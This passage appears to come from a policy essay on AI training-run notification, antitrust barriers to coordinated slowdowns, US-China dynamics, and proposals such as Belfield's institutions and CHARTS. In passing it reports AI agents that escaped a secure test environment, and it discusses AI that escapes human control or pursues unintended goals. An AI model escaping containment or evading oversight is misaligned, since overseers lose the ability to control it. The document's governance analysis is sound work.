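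On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent subscribers across the country. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies expressed agreement.

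Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. In late September, for instance, OpenAI said it was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The suit may well fail, since public statements of support are weaker evidence than a contract. But because it came six days after the statements, company lawyers will be wary of any formal promise to notify competitors.

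### The debate on an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption or a new law.

AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

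Past cases give some reason for suspicion. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court could reject a similar defence from AI companies, although it might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market.

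Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work current antitrust law allows. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for it than the debate suggests. In practice, according to an article in Just Security, company lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere, and busy researchers may not bother to ask.

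Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would suit an exchange of notices, since the companies could submit the exact form they meant to use. But it would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

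Congress has considered going further. Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on 23 July. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still before the Judiciary Committee.

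The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about listed risks, including AI that helps make weapons, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself, and theft or secret development by states such as China. Companies could also agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The exemption could therefore help them win a lawsuit, but they would still have to pay to defend it.

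This bill is poorly suited to routine notices of training runs. The sender would have to connect the run with a listed risk, and the bill does not protect exchanges of cost information. Anyone could work out from the earlier model notice that the run needs 350 million chip-hours, or about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. A court would have to decide whether dates and the number of chips reveal costs.

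A legal duty to notify the government would avoid most of these problems. Felstead argues that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring, and the government could then decide what competitors should learn. If Congress does not act, each company could sign a separate contract with an independent body that would pass its notices to governments but not to other companies. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for pauses easier to defend than a direct agreement, though still risky. The arrangement should be safer for notices, because one company's notice would not oblige another to stop.

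### What a rival could do with a notice

Even a notice between governments could speed up a race. The developer in the model notice plans to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 25 July. If a competitor were preparing a run of the same size on 100,000 chips, it could move another 50,000 from serving customers to training and shorten its run from 146 days to 97. It would not have to build anything, so it could react within the six weeks' notice.

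This is a good reason to send other states only the shorter version of the notice, without the end date or the exact compute. A notice could also slow a competitor down. A company that expected a rival's model in April could spend longer on safety tests if it learned that training would not begin until March. The effect depends on what the competitor believed beforehand. Companies already react to rumours and satellite images, so secrecy does not prevent a race either.

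Notices could also help foreign spies steal a valuable model by revealing where it will be and when. The location of a very large site is usually public, but the dates would help a thief who wanted the parameters near the end of training. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. None could therefore be expected to stop criminal syndicates or dishonest employees, let alone a capable state. Withholding notices would do little to protect such a company from a state that can already break in. Weaker thieves would gain more from a leaked notice, so limiting the number of recipients makes sense.

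Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that even allies hesitate to share information that reveals a military system's design. They suggest exchanging test results, which show what a model can do but are less likely to reveal how its developer built it. Managed access during inspections also helps protect design information.

### What happens after the run

Unlike a military exercise, which ends when the troops go home, a training run leaves behind a model that its owner can copy onto thousands of chips, sell or lose to a thief. Other states may therefore care more about what happens after the run than about the run itself.

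A regime could require a closing notice with the total compute, the results of agreed tests and any plan to publish the parameters. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run it, and the regime could not track every copy. This seriously limits what notification can achieve. It also makes early notice more useful than late notice, because a government can still ask for better security or more tests before training begins.

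### Which side would gain more

Transparency usually benefits the less informed side more. There are more public records of American data centres than of Chinese ones, so an equal exchange would probably give the United States more new information than it would give China.

The United States could still lose more from the exchange, because its companies are ahead. American notices would show Chinese developers how large a run they needed to match, so the United States has a reason to hide its plans. China also has a reason for secrecy, because its notices would mostly show how far behind it was, and perhaps how many smuggled chips it used.

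The two governments could start with a less revealing exchange, in which each tells the other twice a year whether it knows of any run above 10²⁷ FLOP planned for the next six months. A yes or no would reveal little about any company, but a false "no" would be a clear breach if the run were later discovered.

### Notice without limits

A regime that only requires governments to announce training runs could make a dangerous race look respectable. Governments could file every notice on time while the runs kept getting larger, and politicians could cite the notices as proof that everything was under control. People who want a halt, such as those who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, might then find it harder to win support.

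On the other hand, nobody can enforce a limit without knowing who is training what. In November 1990, European states adopted the first Vienna Document and signed the CFE Treaty's limits on weapons within days of each other, so transparency did not prevent limits there. But relations between the two alliances were improving quickly at the time, so the example is weaker evidence about two rivals that are both expanding. In that situation, the critics may be right that governments would agree to notices but not to limits.

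### Why partial notice could still help

A government with little information tends to plan for the worst. If an American official took the highest estimate of smuggled chips, one million H100s, and feared that they were all in a single Chinese cluster, the official would have to expect a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 146 days.

Suppose China then gave notice that its largest run would stay below 10²⁷ FLOP. The official might see an 80 per cent chance that the notice was honest and keep the worst case for the remaining 20 per cent. The average of the two upper figures would be:

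0.8 × 10²⁷ + 0.2 × (5 × 10²⁷) = 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 64 per cent below the original figure, even though the official still has doubts. A government that feared for its survival and planned only for the worst case would need inspections, because the calculation would not persuade it.

Some notices have also continued after relations collapsed. Shoker and colleagues report that during its war against Ukraine, Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States under a Cold War arrangement, although it had already stopped carrying out the Vienna Document. Russia probably treated the two differently because both countries would be in danger if one mistook a missile test for an attack. Notices of training runs might also last if both governments came to fear misjudging a run. But Shoker and colleagues think states will join such measures only if they see the risks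 in a similar way, and the United States and China have not publicly described large training runs as a danger of this kind.

### Where the parties stand

The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI but negotiates directly with China. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, Trump dismissed the company leaders' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reported. That month, his government agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with China. In October, the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

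A promise between two governments would fit this policy much better than a new global agency, but trade policy could still hinder it. A day after the summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

Chinese leaders sound more willing to accept rules. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasted Trump's repeated dismissal of AI fears with Xi's view that the technology must develop under human control. China proposed a global initiative on AI in October 2023. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that tied stricter rules to training compute, as the EU and the Biden administration did. But none of this commits China to telling other states about its training runs.

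In a 2026 opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Those talks could include notice of training, which would have to come months earlier.

The EU is in the best position to begin, because the European Commission already receives notices from developers, including foreign ones. It could exchange short summaries of these notices with other governments if it found a way to protect the trade secrets in them. It also has a strong interest in doing so, since most of the largest runs take place outside the EU. But the EU cannot make up for the absence of the United States or China.

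In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Huamani, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Notice and verification of training runs would be useful tools, but notice alone would not provide the ability to slow development, which the signatories wanted. The subscribers' lawsuit cites the letter as an early sign of coordination, although American courts generally protect joint requests to the government.

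Anthropic has gone further than the letter. Felstead quotes the company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company with that policy needs reliable information about its competitors' training runs, but it cannot safely collect that information from them under current law.

### Belfield's institutions, the conditional treaty and CHARTS

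Belfield proposes building an international system from national rules. Companies would first notify their own government of planned frontier runs. Later, they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval, as some companies do for rocket launches. Owners of the largest data centres would give auditors anonymised reports on how their chips were used.

Auditors could check these reports by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that its owner had declared idle should return a solution promptly, and a delay would suggest that it was busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn nothing about the computation. The test would be less useful for chips that serve customers, because those chips can be busy for legitimate reasons.

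An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national rules and monitor them. It would also promote research and share AI's benefits, so that states would gain from joining. A Secure Chips Agreement would add pressure by allowing only states with certified rules to import advanced chips. Belfield thought the agreement would work because many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under comparable export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

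The agreement would have less influence over China now that Huawei's chips fill large Chinese data centres. China already faces American export controls, so a threat to withhold chips would add little, and the United States would instead have to offer chips it currently refuses to sell. Belfield's fourth institution, an American-led project in which allies would train frontier models together, would make notices among those allies almost unnecessary but could alarm China.

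In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty that would require strict oversight of all AI development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine each developer's models, management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards) is a 2023 proposal for an agreement to regulate training runs in the United States, China and other countries. It aims to prevent catastrophes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its author thought such an agreement would be possible only after a "risk awareness moment", when political leaders, and probably the public, became worried enough to accept extreme measures. Even then, and with strong lobbying,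 the author put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40 per cent. The author estimated that a signed agreement would take around four years from that moment, and likely between two and eight.

If the largest data centre's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years before the agreement was signed.

| Design | Limits | What would remain without them |
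|---|---|---|
| Belfield's national rules and agency | Approval before training and release | Notices, usage reports, audits and international monitoring |
| Belfield's chip agreement | No advanced chips for states outside the system | A chip registry and random audits |
| Conditional treaty | Power to pause development | Audits above a compute threshold |
| CHARTS | Restrictions on training runs | Methods for monitoring how developers use chips |

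Belfield's national rules and agency would keep the most, because notice and usage reports come before the approvals and do not depend on them. But states would lose a major incentive to join if they could buy chips without doing so. The conditional treaty would keep a strong form of observation, but it would need a clear duty to announce runs in advance so that auditors could arrive before training ended.

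Without restrictions on training, CHARTS would lose its main purpose. The proposal does suggest that governments might accept weaker controls on training for reasons they already care about, such as competition between states. An exchange of notices could start for those reasons, before governments share a fear of catastrophe.
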